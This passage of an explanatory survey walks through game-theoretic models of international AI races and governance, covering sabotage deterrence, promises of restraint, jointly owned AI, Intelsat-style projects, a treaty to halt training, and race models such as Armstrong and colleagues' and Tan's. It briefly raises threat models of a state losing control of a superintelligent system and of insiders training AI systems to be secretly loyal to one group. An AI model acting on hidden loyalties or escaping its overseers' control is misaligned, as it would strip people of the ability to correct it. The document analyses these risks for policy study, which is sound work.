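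MAIM's inventors want states to publish their escalation ladders in advance, which would help with this problem if each step were tied to something other states could observe. Brundage proposes a stronger version, in which states first agree on safety and security standards, with graded responses to violations: loss of access to chips, then trade sanctions, and in extreme cases military threats by a coalition. He distinguishes this from a preventive strike because the violator would have broken a known rule. Under MAIM alone, each state decides for itself when a rival has gone too far.

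*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) puts this idea into a draft treaty. The treaty would permit action against a state that tried to build superintelligence, up to narrowly targeted air strikes. Such action would be allowed only after diplomacy had failed, and an attack would have to stop once the threat was gone. Similar agreements often leave such threats unstated, but according to the commentary on the draft, writing them down makes the incentives clearer and sets limits on their misuse. The commentary assumes that world leaders will be willing to act once they understand the danger, but adds that the threat must also deter any governments that are not persuaded.

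The greatest danger is that retaliation escalates. Suppose sabotage is certain to preserve the balance, so that B gets 3 instead of 1.9, but might also lead to a nuclear war in which B loses 50. B then gains from sabotage only if the chance of war is below 1.1 in 50, or about 2 per cent. If B expected to get nothing from a world in which A dominated, it would accept a chance of up to 6 per cent. The numbers are arbitrary, but they show that even a small risk of escalation can leave a state worse off for carrying out its threat. A covert operation that spoils a training run probably carries a risk below such a limit, but a missile attack on a data centre in China or the United States may well exceed it.

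Harsher sabotage is more likely to work, but threats to use it are less believable. A published escalation ladder does not remove this trade-off, but it could make clear that an attacker has limited aims. This matters because the victim must guess whether a strike on its data centres is the whole operation or the beginning of a larger war. It may guess wrong if it relies on the same networks to run its AI and to warn it of nuclear attack.

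### Making the shift smaller

Several critics of threats would rather reduce how much a state stands to lose if a rival pulls ahead. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* calls MAIM compelling but proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) take a similar view in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. (Mueller also worked on the earlier RAND commentary on MAIM.) Frelinger and Mueller blame the danger on the expectation that the first state to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. Drawing on what stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry, they want to make a country's AI systems and the industry behind them more resilient, so that it could withstand a rival's breakthrough without having to strike first or give up its own progress.

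In the shifting-power model, B has no reason to attack if its defences are good enough that A's breakthrough lowers B's chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.45 instead of 0.3. B can protect its power grid, networks and nuclear forces without A's permission and without knowing exactly what A is doing. Such measures are also less likely than sabotage to start a war by mistake. However, they take years, and they only help if B's leaders trust them, which they wouldn't if they thought superintelligence could overcome any defence.

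Fearon points out that a rising state may also have good reason to give away some of its new strength if doing so prevents an attack. European powers once had a similar practice, in which a state that gained territory was expected to let the others make compensating gains. In the illustration, A would have to transfer enough strength to keep B's chance of winning above about 0.42. A would give up most of the shift in its favour, but if it would lose 2 by fighting, it could still expect about 7 from peace instead of 3 from war.

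## Restraint and shared ownership

A state that is about to pull ahead could keep all of its new strength and promise not to use it to threaten anyone's survival, or it could build the system jointly with others so that nobody controls it alone. Either way, it has to convince rivals that it will honor the arrangement even once it is strong enough to get away with breaking it.

### Promising not to trample

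In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest ask how the United States could reassure its rivals if AI seemed likely to give it a decisive strategic advantage. They define "trampling" as using such an advantage to threaten another country's survival. Under restraint, the United States would keep its powerful AI but choose not to trample anyone. The aim is to protect the United States itself, which would suffer severe harm in a preventive war even if it won.

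Patell and Guest see two main obstacles. The first, which they call the power shift problem, is that a country's conduct while others can still punish it is poor evidence of how it will behave when they can't. The second, the type shift problem, is that intentions change. The same leaders may become more ambitious once domination is within reach, and a new government may want different things, so a rival that believes today's president is sincere could still fear the next one.

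Private companies lead American AI development, but rivals may not distinguish them from the government. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military analysts treated AlphaGo, the Go-playing program built by Google's DeepMind, as a sign of American state power.

### What a promise has to cost

Promises alone prove little, so a leader might try to show good faith by giving something up. Suppose an aggressive leader would gain 10 from dominating its rivals, a restrained leader would gain nothing from it, and either would lose 2 from a preventive war. Only the leader knows which type it is.

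The leader cannot prove its good intentions by openly spending money. A restrained leader will pay at most 2, because avoiding the war is worth only that much to it. An aggressive leader will pay up to 12, because peace also lets it gain 10 by trampling. An aggressive leader would therefore pay any price that a restrained leader would, and only an aggressive leader would pay between 2 and 12. Commitments to spend money later, such as the upkeep of a foreign base, fail for the same reason if the leader pays whether or not it tramples anyone.

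A penalty for trampling is more useful. If the penalty is at least 10, even an aggressive leader gains nothing by breaking its promise, so the rival no longer needs to know which kind of leader it faces.

The usual penalty for breaking a promise is a damaged reputation, but Patell and Guest doubt this would be enough to deter a leading country. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the United States gained from it. Other governments could refuse to cooperate in future, but a dominant country might not need their cooperation. The leading country could instead hand over something valuable in advance and recover it only by keeping its word. This doesn't depend on outrage, but the deposit must be worth as much to the country as domination.

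### What the United States could do

Since no single measure is likely to be enough, Patell and Guest suggest combining several. Regular diplomacy would help rivals notice changes in American aims and help Americans find out whether rivals believed their assurances. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into their model specifications, the documents that describe how an AI system should behave. The president could appoint military leaders with a record of using force sparingly.

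The Pentagon could also stop using a rule that lets it hide details of some secret weapons programmes from all but a few members of Congress, at least for weapons developed with AI. Congress could demand a say before any first strike, but it would have to word the law carefully. A bill introduced in 2014 defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. That definition could miss an attack by AI systems, which might involve no soldiers and be over in hours. Presidents can also delay telling Congress about covert operations, and a covert operation would be an obvious way to use a decisive advantage.

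These steps would make breaking the promise slower and more embarrassing. A stronger approach would be to make trampling impossible, for example by building AI systems that lack the necessary abilities or refuse to help. Developers cannot yet make such refusals reliable, and anyone who has a model's weights can remove them cheaply. Rivals would have to inspect the systems they knew about and satisfy themselves that there were no secret ones.

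Even a system that never designed a weapon might make scientific discoveries that engineers could turn into weapons, or help build a successor without the same limits. A developer could try to make each generation pass its limits on to the next. But this would make mistakes in the original design harder to correct, and someone could use the same method to lock in worse principles.

Patell and Guest also consider three mechanisms that are well outside current policy:

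- **Escrow.** The United States would place assets with a third party and lose them if it broke its promise. It could keep many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely, for example, which would avoid having to set a date for their return. The host could seize or destroy the chips if the United States trampled anyone. But a dominant United States might recover them by force, or be rich enough not to miss them.
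- **Active shields.** These are weapons that work only after an enemy has attacked, or only within a certain area. They would have to make up most of the American arsenal, and rivals would need to know that nobody could remove the limits. Each side would also have reason to deceive the sensors, the United States to unlock its weapons and its enemies to keep them locked. A weapon that only has to know where it is would be harder to fool than one that has to judge who started a war.
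- **Automatic degradation.** An American first strike would trigger the locking or destruction of important American assets, such as the power supply to military data centres. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran had a similar structure, because United Nations sanctions would return automatically after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to stop them. A false alarm could be disastrous, but an override would give the United States a way to escape the penalty.

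### When rivals are unsure

Patell and Guest conclude that a rival would be hard to reassure if it were sure the United States would gain a decisive advantage and want to override its interests. Reassuring it might take both a large policy effort and technical breakthroughs. They consider it more realistic that rivals would be uncertain, and think restraint is much more practical in that case.

In their model, a rival refrains from preventive war only if *p* ≤ *c*/*V*<sub>B</sub>, where *p* is the chance that the leader will turn aggressive, *c* is the cost of war to the rival and *V*<sub>B</sub> is its loss from being trampled. If war would cost the rival 10 and being trampled would cost it 50, it can tolerate a risk of up to 20 per cent. Suppose the rival thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that the United States would turn aggressive if it had a decisive advantage. If the rival is certain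 that the United States will gain one, the risk is 40 per cent, twice what it can tolerate. But if it sees a 50 per cent chance that such an advantage is possible, and a 50 per cent chance that the United States would gain it if so, the risk falls to 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 10 per cent, and the rival has no reason to attack even if the United States does nothing to reassure it.

Reassurance could backfire, because new rules for AI-derived weapons might suggest that such weapons were coming. In the same calculation, if the rules lowered the rival's estimate of American aggression from 40 to 30 per cent but raised the other two probabilities from 50 to 80 per cent, the total risk would almost double, from 10 to about 19 per cent. Patell and Guest acknowledge this danger but expect the benefits to outweigh it, because a new rule is weak evidence of a decisive advantage.

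Sabotage is also harder than war to prevent by reassurance. A covert operation that cost the rival only 1 would be worthwhile if it removed a risk of more than 2 per cent. Promises of restraint might therefore prevent missile strikes without stopping cyberattacks.

### One system with several owners

Restraint leaves the leader in control of the system, whereas joint ownership would give the leader's rivals a say in what the system does. The owners would have to decide how much weight to give each owner's interests. A policy is efficient if no alternative would make one owner better off without making another worse off. The economist John Harsanyi proved that, if the owners agree about the facts, an efficient policy maximises a weighted sum of their interests, with weights that stay fixed.

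*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) showed that the result changes if the owners hold different beliefs. The system must then judge what is good for each owner by that owner's beliefs, and multiply each owner's weight by the probability that the owner gave to what the system has since observed. Suppose two owners start with equal weight, and one gives an event a probability of 0.9 while the other gives it 0.1. Their weights become 9 to 1 if the event happens and 1 to 9 if it doesn't. If the first event happens, and so does a second to which the owners gave the same probabilities, the weights become 81 to 1.

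Critch and Russell illustrate this with a cake. Alice and Bob each value half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30. Alice is 90 per cent sure that it will be red, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will be green. Neither cares about the colour, but if they bet on it, with Alice getting the whole cake if it is red and Bob getting it if it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, compared with 20 from an even split.

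The changing weights produce this bet. If the cake is red, Alice's interests count nine times as much as Bob's, so giving her the whole cake scores 9 × 30 = 270, while splitting it scores 9 × 20 + 1 × 20 = 200. With fixed, equal weights, the system would always split the cake, because 20 + 20 is more than 30.

The bet could matter for arms races. If Alice and Bob were states and each expected 22 from building its own system, neither would accept an even split worth 20, but both would accept the bet. Over-optimism, which usually makes agreement harder, makes a deal possible here. Critch and Russell hoped that systems designed for joint ownership would give countries less reason to race, and therefore more time to make AI safe.

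### Would states accept the bet?

States would have good reasons to refuse. Suppose one government thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that AI will soon improve very quickly, and another thinks the chance is 10 per cent. If AI does improve that quickly, the sceptical government loses most of its influence just as the system becomes powerful enough to decide that government's future. It would then have a strong reason to break the agreement. Critch and Russell note that the owners must still be willing to honour the contract after the bets have been settled, and they do not model owners who keep some control over the system after building it.

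The result also assumes that the owners know each other's beliefs and still disagree. Governments often hide what they think, and might lie about it to get better odds. They might also try to influence the events they have bet on.

A state that cares mainly about security might hope that the system would protect it even after a lost bet. The system would do so if extra influence were worth little to the winner. If the whole cake were worth only 22 to Alice, the system would still split it after one red cake, because giving it all to her would score 9 × 22 = 198, while splitting it would score 200. But at weights of 81 to 1, the system would give her everything, because that would score 1,782 and splitting it only 1,640. A state that needed to keep its share would want a guarantee that didn't depend on the weights.

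States would therefore probably demand fixed votes, a veto over the most important decisions and a guaranteed share of the benefits. They might also want physical control over part of the system and a date for renegotiation. The founders of Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites, agreed to several of these terms. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains that the United States could have built the network alone in the 1960s, but chose to work with its allies because it wanted a quick propaganda victory over the Soviet Union and influence in developing countries.

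Under the interim agreements of 1964, the United States had 60.1 per cent of the votes and could never fall below 50.5 per cent. Important decisions also needed 12.5 per cent from other members, so they required some European support. For some of these decisions, the requirement fell to 8.5 per cent after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly that share, so Europe could delay these decisions but not block them. In return for its early dominance, the United States promised to renegotiate, and from 1973 the new terms capped its vote at 40 per cent.

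The allies could accept temporary American control because everyone expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, strengthening the Europeans' position in the later talks. If AI is likely to widen the leader's advantage, the leader has less reason to promise that its control will be temporary, and the others have less reason to believe it.

### A single Western project

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines whether Western governments should instead merge their countries' AGI projects into one, which would probably work closely with the American government. A merger would end the race between Western companies, although teams inside the project might still compete. Pooling the companies' chips might also lengthen the West's lead over China, giving the project time to slow down when AI became most dangerous. The merged project could be more secure,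 since it would have more resources and fewer separate systems to defend.

China might respond to a merger by combining its own projects, blockading Taiwan or trying harder to steal the model weights. The merged project's lead over the West's rivals might also be less useful than it seems, because pausing would be politically hard for a project set up to beat China. Forethought therefore couldn't say whether a merger would intensify the race between the two countries or ease it.

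The effect within the United States is clearer, since the project's managers and the government would hold most of the power and decide what access to sell to everyone else. Without competitors to keep up with, the project could keep its best systems for itself instead of selling them. The government could require it to let many companies adapt and resell its models, but could later reverse that policy.

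A merger would also make abuses harder to notice. Someone inside the project might train its AI systems to be secretly loyal to one person or group, and fewer outside experts would be able to discover this. Forethought thinks this would raise the risk of a coup and a permanent dictatorship. Foreign governments would also have reason to worry, because there would be fewer independent American experts to warn the world of plans to misuse AI abroad.

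Forethought's best guess is that a merger would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power, though it stresses that this is very uncertain. The conclusion depends partly on the judgement that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI is below 10 per cent. Someone who thought this risk much higher, and thought a merger would reduce it, could reasonably disagree. Forethought also suggests ways to limit a leading company's advantage without a merger, such as requiring it to sell its competitors any model trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best one.

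### An Intelsat for AI

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by William MacAskill, uses Intelsat as the model for a joint project. The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire one or more companies to build AGI, and no member could train frontier systems outside the project without permission.

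The United States would hold 52 per cent of the shares, and the other founders would together hold 15 per cent. Another 10 per cent would go to countries "in good standing", and the remaining 23 per cent would be for sale. Votes would be proportional to shares, so the United States could decide most questions alone. Major decisions, such as what values to give the AI and when to release it, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders.

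The first of these limits could be weaker than it looks. The project would sell the 23 per cent in stages, and companies that bought shares would have no vote. If the rules counted only shares held by countries, the United States would begin with 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5 per cent, more than two thirds. The only real check on the United States would then be the requirement that six of the nine founders agree.

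The plan adds physical safeguards against an American takeover. Half of the data centres would be outside the United States, much like chips in escrow. The leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches, and each country would hold part of the encrypted model weights. But the system needs usable weights while it runs, and half of its computers would be in the United States. If any founder could use a kill switch alone, it could also threaten to shut the project down. The earlier Intelsat study left open whether anyone could enforce the rules against a member with a decisive strategic advantage.

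Countries outside the project could join the 10 per cent group if they did not attack members or train frontier systems without permission. They would receive a share of the profits, access to some of the project's models, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. The remaining countries would lose all AI-related trade. To be in good standing, a country would have to prove it had not exceeded the limit on computing power, but the draft treaty does not specify how inspectors would check.

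China could join the project and buy shares, but it would not be a founder. MacAskill left Taiwan out of the founding group to make Chinese membership more likely. Even so, China might see the project as an American-led alliance against it, particularly since the project would train systems perhaps three or ten times larger than anyone would otherwise build. America's allies would hold the kill switches and the pieces of the weights, and they have less to fear from American domination than China does. China would have more reason to trust these safeguards if it, or a country it trusted, controlled some of them.

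MacAskill thinks the project could leave more time for safety and be less likely to end in dictatorship than a purely American one, because each member would fear domination by the others and demand checks. He is less sure that it would be better than private development under good regulation, partly because it too would concentrate power. He also suggests that other countries could press the United States to join by threatening to withhold chip-making equipment, or even to attack American data centres. Creating the project might therefore cause the kind of crisis it is meant to prevent.

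### A coordinated halt

Under a halt, nobody would control a superintelligent system because building one would be banned. A draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, borrowing from treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute set out a plan led by the United States and China. They estimate that a Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States paused alone, and that someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years if both countries paused without enforcing the halt elsewhere.

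Their limits apply to the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a system. They would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. The upper limit is below the amount used to train DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup>) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10<sup>24</sup>). People could keep using existing systems.

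A fixed limit becomes less strict as training methods improve. If better methods halved the computing needed each year, then after three years a permitted run of 10<sup>24</sup> operations would be equivalent to one of 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> today, which is more than either of those models used. The plan therefore also bans some research on AI algorithms.

Chips are easier to monitor than research. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. Inspectors would at first need continuous physical access to the chips at these sites. Governments would look for hidden chips by tracking sales and electricity use, making surprise inspections and encouraging whistleblowers. They would also interview researchers to detect banned work.

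A government that expelled the inspectors would reveal its intentions at once, but it might already have thousands of chips ready to use. The halt would be safest if the other countries could respond before that government built a dangerous system. A low limit on training helps because the violator would start further from building one.

An executive council, initially made up of the United States and China, would take power over AI. Other countries could receive security guarantees and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and could face sanctions if they refused to join. They might resent rules made and enforced by the two strongest countries. The plan would also give up the American lead, and its inspections could leak secrets. At home, governments would need wide powers over chips and researchers. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues admit that these powers could help authoritarian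 rulers, but think the current path is more dangerous.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), from the same institute, rates the risk of war as low under a halt and high under an American national project. It rates the risk of a lasting bad regime as medium under a halt and high under the national project. These ratings are judgements by people who favour a halt, not model results. The paper also recommends that governments build the means to stop AI development before they agree to stop it. This might be easier to negotiate than an immediate halt, because neither country would have to give up its AI programme at first. But a rival that feared it would be unable to resume development after a halt might still try to get ahead before those means were in place.

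## Near-equal developers in a race

Without an agreement to restrain or share AI, developers with similar abilities may skip safety work to finish first. This is a social dilemma in Clifton's sense. Every developer would prefer that all of them take care, but each can gain by taking a little less care than the others. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives the best-known model of this problem.

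### How competition reduces safety

In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and some maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI works with probability 0.7 and causes a disaster for everyone with probability 0.3. The losers' precautions don't affect the risk.

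A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. A team does not care who wins if enmity is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if enmity is 1. The model leaves out teams that would rather have a disaster than lose.

The maximum capability, µ, measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. A team that drops all its precautions adds 1 to its score. This rarely changes the winner when capabilities range from 0 to 10, but it can outweigh any difference in skill when they range from 0 to 0.5.

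Armstrong and colleagues look for an equilibrium, in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice. Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, as might happen if laboratories know their budgets and staff but not how hard AI will be to build. If a team lowers its safety level, *s*, by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. But if there are *n* teams, it would have won anyway in one case in *n*, and in those cases its AI is now 0.01 more likely to cause a disaster. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = µ/(*en*). If µ/(*en*) is more than 1, the teams choose complete safety.

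With µ at 2 and enmity at 1, two teams choose complete safety and there is no risk of disaster. Five teams choose a safety level of only 0.4, so the risk is 60 per cent. A team with four rivals has a one in five chance of winning, compared with one in two for a team with a single rival, so it has less to lose if its carelessness causes a disaster.

The result changes if teams know more. With µ still at 2, the formulas give these risks of disaster:

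| What each team knows | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No one's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Lower enmity never increases the risk in this model. Adding teams usually increases it, except when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. With µ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five reduces the risk from 3 per cent to about 1.3 per cent, because only weak teams cut corners in this case and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two.

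Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest that teams merge, share discoveries or agree on common aims. Their model covers only accident risk, so it leaves out the danger that a merged project would concentrate power.

### Why knowing more can be dangerous

A team that knows only its own capability takes more care the stronger it is. With two teams and enmity at 1, each team's safety level is half its capability, so a team with a capability of 2 takes full precautions and a team with a capability of 0.5 takes very few. The stronger team wins, so the risk is high only if both teams are weak.

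When every team's capability is public, the leader's safety level depends on how close the next team is. Suppose the leader is 0.2 ahead and enmity is 1. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the second team could win by choosing any level below 0.3, such as 0.29. It would do so because it prefers a 0.29 chance of its own success to a rival's victory, which it values at 0. The leader can prevent this only by lowering its own safety level to 0.2, at which point the second team could win only by making a disaster certain. The leader still wins, but with an 80 per cent risk of disaster. In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

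Two strong teams can easily have similar capabilities, so public information can make a race dangerous even when everyone is skilled. But public information is sometimes safer than private information. If µ and enmity are both 0.5, two teams face a 78 per cent risk when each knows only its own capabilities, compared with 67 per cent when everything is public.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, find that information can lead states to compete less if they discover they are far apart, or to cut safety drastically if they discover they are close. They also find that public information is less risky than private information unless the race is highly decisive, meaning that a small lead in performance makes victory much more likely. Armstrong and colleagues' race is as decisive as possible, because the highest score wins,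 however small the margin.

So whether AI developers should know how close their rivals are depends partly on the value of a small lead. If a lead of a few weeks brings only a few weeks of extra sales, openness may reduce the pressure to rush by showing some developers that they are too far ahead or behind to gain from it. If the same lead could bring lasting dominance, learning that a rival is close might be the most dangerous thing a developer could learn. But secrecy makes it harder to build the trust that an agreement needs, as Armstrong and colleagues point out.

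### When a safer technology makes a race more dangerous

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft, models two states that can wait for a better moment, unlike the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Each state gradually moves through three levels of knowledge about a technology. At the third level, the technology is safe and certain to work. Before then, a state can wait or deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build. At the second level, it can also deploy a weaker version that it understands better. A more powerful version improves a state's chance of winning but raises the risk of a disaster, which would hurt both states and which both consider worse than losing.

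Safety research can make such a race more dangerous, because lowering the risk of disaster can make states more willing to deploy powerful AI. In an example where one state is ahead and enmity is 0.3, both states hold off if the most powerful version has more than about a 20 per cent risk of disaster, and they deploy only the weaker version if the laggard catches up. If the risk is below about 17 per cent, both immediately deploy the most powerful version they have.

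If researchers reduce this risk from 21 to 16 per cent, then with the draft's other numbers, the chance that the race ends in disaster rises from about 4 per cent to about 17 per cent, because the states start to deploy the most powerful version, which they had avoided as too risky. Further safety improvements then reduce the overall risk, because the states have no riskier option to move to.

This effect is called risk compensation. It is less of a problem between bitter enemies, who may be willing to deploy the dangerous version anyway. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers might sometimes wait to share safety findings until they can reduce the risk substantially, or work first on making a less powerful version safe. They do not conclude that safety research is generally harmful.

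Their other main result is that a close race can be safer than one with a clear leader when enmity is high and the laggard is capable. A state that is far behind, with a technology that rarely works, has little to gain from taking risks. If its technology works fairly well and it badly wants to avoid losing, it may gamble on deploying early. If it catches up, it can build something just as powerful but safer, so it may become more careful.

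This reverses with less enmity or a less capable laggard. The laggard waits while it is behind, and the danger begins when it catches up, because both states then have a real chance of winning by deploying the weaker version. If that version has a 1 per cent risk of disaster and a one in eight chance of ending the race each time a state tries it, two evenly matched rivals will both wait until the technology is safe only when enmity is 0.16 or less.

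Armstrong and colleagues found that a narrow lead pushes the leader to cut safety, but Stafford and colleagues found that a wider lead can push the laggard to cut it. The results differ partly because states in Stafford and colleagues' model can wait and become safer as they learn. The laggard in that model can also win from behind, so the leader may hurry too, to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster.

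Stafford and colleagues warn against concluding that other countries should widen or close the gap between great powers. Reducing enmity is the more reliable policy, since it never increases the risk of disaster in their model. When more than one equilibrium is possible, they use the one with the least risk, so their numbers are for the best case, and real rivals may not manage to coordinate on that equilibrium.

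### The Manhattan Trap

Rendall and colleagues, who doubt that China is yet committed to racing to superintelligence, point out that being overtaken and provoking a war are familiar dangers of arms races, but losing control to the weapon itself is a new one. Katzke and Futerman, in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that this new danger is greatest under the same assumptions that make a race attractive.

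Katzke and Futerman start from two claims that supporters of an American race to superintelligence usually accept. One is that the first state to build it would gain a decisive military advantage. The other is that governments are rational, understand what is at stake and care most about their own survival. They do not defend these claims, but argue that anyone who believes them should want to avoid a race.

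A system able to defeat every other military could also defeat the military of the state that built it. If that state loses control of the system, it faces an enemy at least as dangerous as the rival it was trying to beat. A decisive advantage requires a very fast jump in capability, since rivals would have time to keep up with slow progress or interfere with it. But a fast jump leaves little time to develop new methods of control, and methods that worked on weaker systems may fail on much stronger ones. The race makes loss of control more likely by drawing money and staff away from safety.

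Winning could be dangerous even if the state keeps control of the system. Whoever runs it, whether a company, a project leader or part of the security services, would have the same overwhelming advantage over the rest of the country. Katzke and Futerman think the United States might therefore lose its liberal democracy in a race meant to defend it. They also expect rivals to try to steal the technology and, if that fails, to consider military action.

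If these dangers are serious enough, the race is a trust dilemma, in which each state wants to hold back as long as the other does. Katzke and Futerman illustrate this with the following payoffs to one state:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 10 | 0 |
| Race | 2 | 1 |

A state that expects its rival to hold back gets 10 by also holding back and 2 by racing. If it expects the rival to race, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are therefore both equilibria. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, racing would be better whatever the rival did.

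So inspections do not have to be perfect. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will too. If mutual restraint were worth only 3, that chance would have to be more than one in two.

Fear can still lead to a race. In another of their examples, the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States does not, and considers that outcome as bad as losing control. The United States therefore goes ahead, but it would hold back if it put China's chance at 5 per cent.

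The weakest part of the argument is the value it assigns to racing alone while the rival holds back. A government that wanted to dominate the world and was confident of controlling the system might value that outcome at 12 instead of 2. Racing would then be its best choice whatever its rival did. Katzke and Futerman exclude this case by assuming that states want security, not expansion. Their argument works against the self-defence case for racing, but it will not persuade a leader who wants world domination.

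They are also optimistic about inspection. They expect a superintelligence project to be easy to tell apart from civilian AI because it would need the largest data centres. They admit this could change if developers learned to spread training over many sites or to train powerful systems with far less computing power.

### Racing despite shared ruin

Tan (*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, 2026, first posted in December 2025) reaches almost the opposite conclusion from a similar starting point. Two players can race to deploy AGI, and a failure would ruin both. Tan finds that they race anyway, and that the size of the catastrophe doesn't affect when they deploy.

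Suppose AGI is worth *V* if it works, which it does with probability π. If it fails, each player loses *D*. Whoever deploys first also pays a cost *I*. The loser's share of the prize is *S*, which Tan takes to be about zero, so the payoffs are:

- Leader: (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*
- Follower: *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*

Suppose deployment is equally likely to succeed, which wins the leader a prize of 60 and the follower nothing, or to cause a catastrophe in which each loses 100. With a deployment cost of 10, the leader can expect 30 − 50 − 10 = −30. The follower can expect −50, because it faces the same risk with no chance of the prize. A developer therefore expects to lose by deploying, but to lose 20 more if it lets its rival deploy instead. If each would lose 1,000 in a catastrophe, the leader can expect −480 and the follower −500, so the difference is still 20.

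The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)*D*, appears in both payoffs, so it cancels out when a player compares them. Going first is the better choice once *V* exceeds *I*/((1 − 2*S*)π), which is 20 in the example. But deployment has a positive expected value for the leader only when *V* exceeds 120, and for the two players together only when it exceeds 220. Tan calls the range between 20 and 120 the "suicide region" because players there deploy even though they expect to lose by doing so. A larger catastrophe raises the upper limit but not the lower one, so the region grows.

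Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A state that does not launch a nuclear attack can expect to survive, so the prospect of a more destructive war gives it more reason to wait. In the AGI race, a player that waits is no safer from the other player's mistakes.

Distrust makes a player more willing to deploy first. If a player thinks its own AGI has a 50 per cent chance of working and its rival's only 45 per cent, it will deploy first once the prize exceeds 10 instead of 20. If it puts the rival's chance at 40 per cent, it will deploy first for any prize. With distrust, the size of the catastrophe does matter, because a player that fears disaster more is more eager to deploy before a rival it considers careless. Tan therefore doubts that a limited AI disaster would slow the race unless it led governments to change the payoffs.

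### Where the two arguments part

The two arguments differ on what happens if one side holds back. In *The Manhattan Trap*, the other side may hold back too, and then nobody builds the system. In Tan's argument, the race is already under way, so the rival's acceleration is "the default rather than a strategic choice to be deterred" and a side that holds back goes second. Tan draws the same contrast with a 2025 RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which states choose whether to cooperate before the race begins.

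The difference is easy to see if we add the missing option to Tan's example. Suppose both players get 0 if neither deploys, and each has an even chance of being first if both race. With a prize of 60 and a catastrophe that costs each player 100, the payoffs to one player are:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0 | −50 |
| Race | −30 | −40 |

This is a trust dilemma, as is every case in the suicide region, where deploying alone is by definition worse than leaving things as they are. A player should hold back if it thinks there is more than a 25 per cent chance that its rival will. If the catastrophe would mean a loss of 1,000 for each player, that threshold falls to about 2 per cent. The size of the catastrophe therefore matters a great deal once restraint is possible.

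Tan's result is best read as a warning about the end of a race, when a player is convinced that its rival will deploy no matter what the player does. Katzke and Futerman's argument fits an earlier stage, when each government can still influence the other's decision. Even late in the race, Tan's assumption may be too strong. Safety in the model improves with time, so a rival that felt less pressure might deploy later and more safely. Waiting would then reduce the risk of catastrophe, and the two expected losses would no longer cancel out.

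*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) gets both results from one model. Two states each choose between racing, which carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, and pausing to make their systems safe. A state that pauses is slower but may still win, so its caution can prevent a disaster even if its rival races. Both states pause if they fear catastrophe enough relative to the value of winning, and both race if they fear it too little, especially when they are nearly level. At intermediate levels of fear, they may face a trust dilemma, or the leader may pause while the laggard races, much like the capable laggard in *Safety Not Guaranteed*.

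Roussel and colleagues find that a mutual pause becomes easier to sustain as the winner's advantage shrinks, or if neither state is sure that superintelligence is possible. The states act on how dangerous they believe AI to be, so confident governments could race to develop a technology that frightened ones would pause. The paper is a preprint and has not been peer reviewed.

### A guaranteed share for the loser

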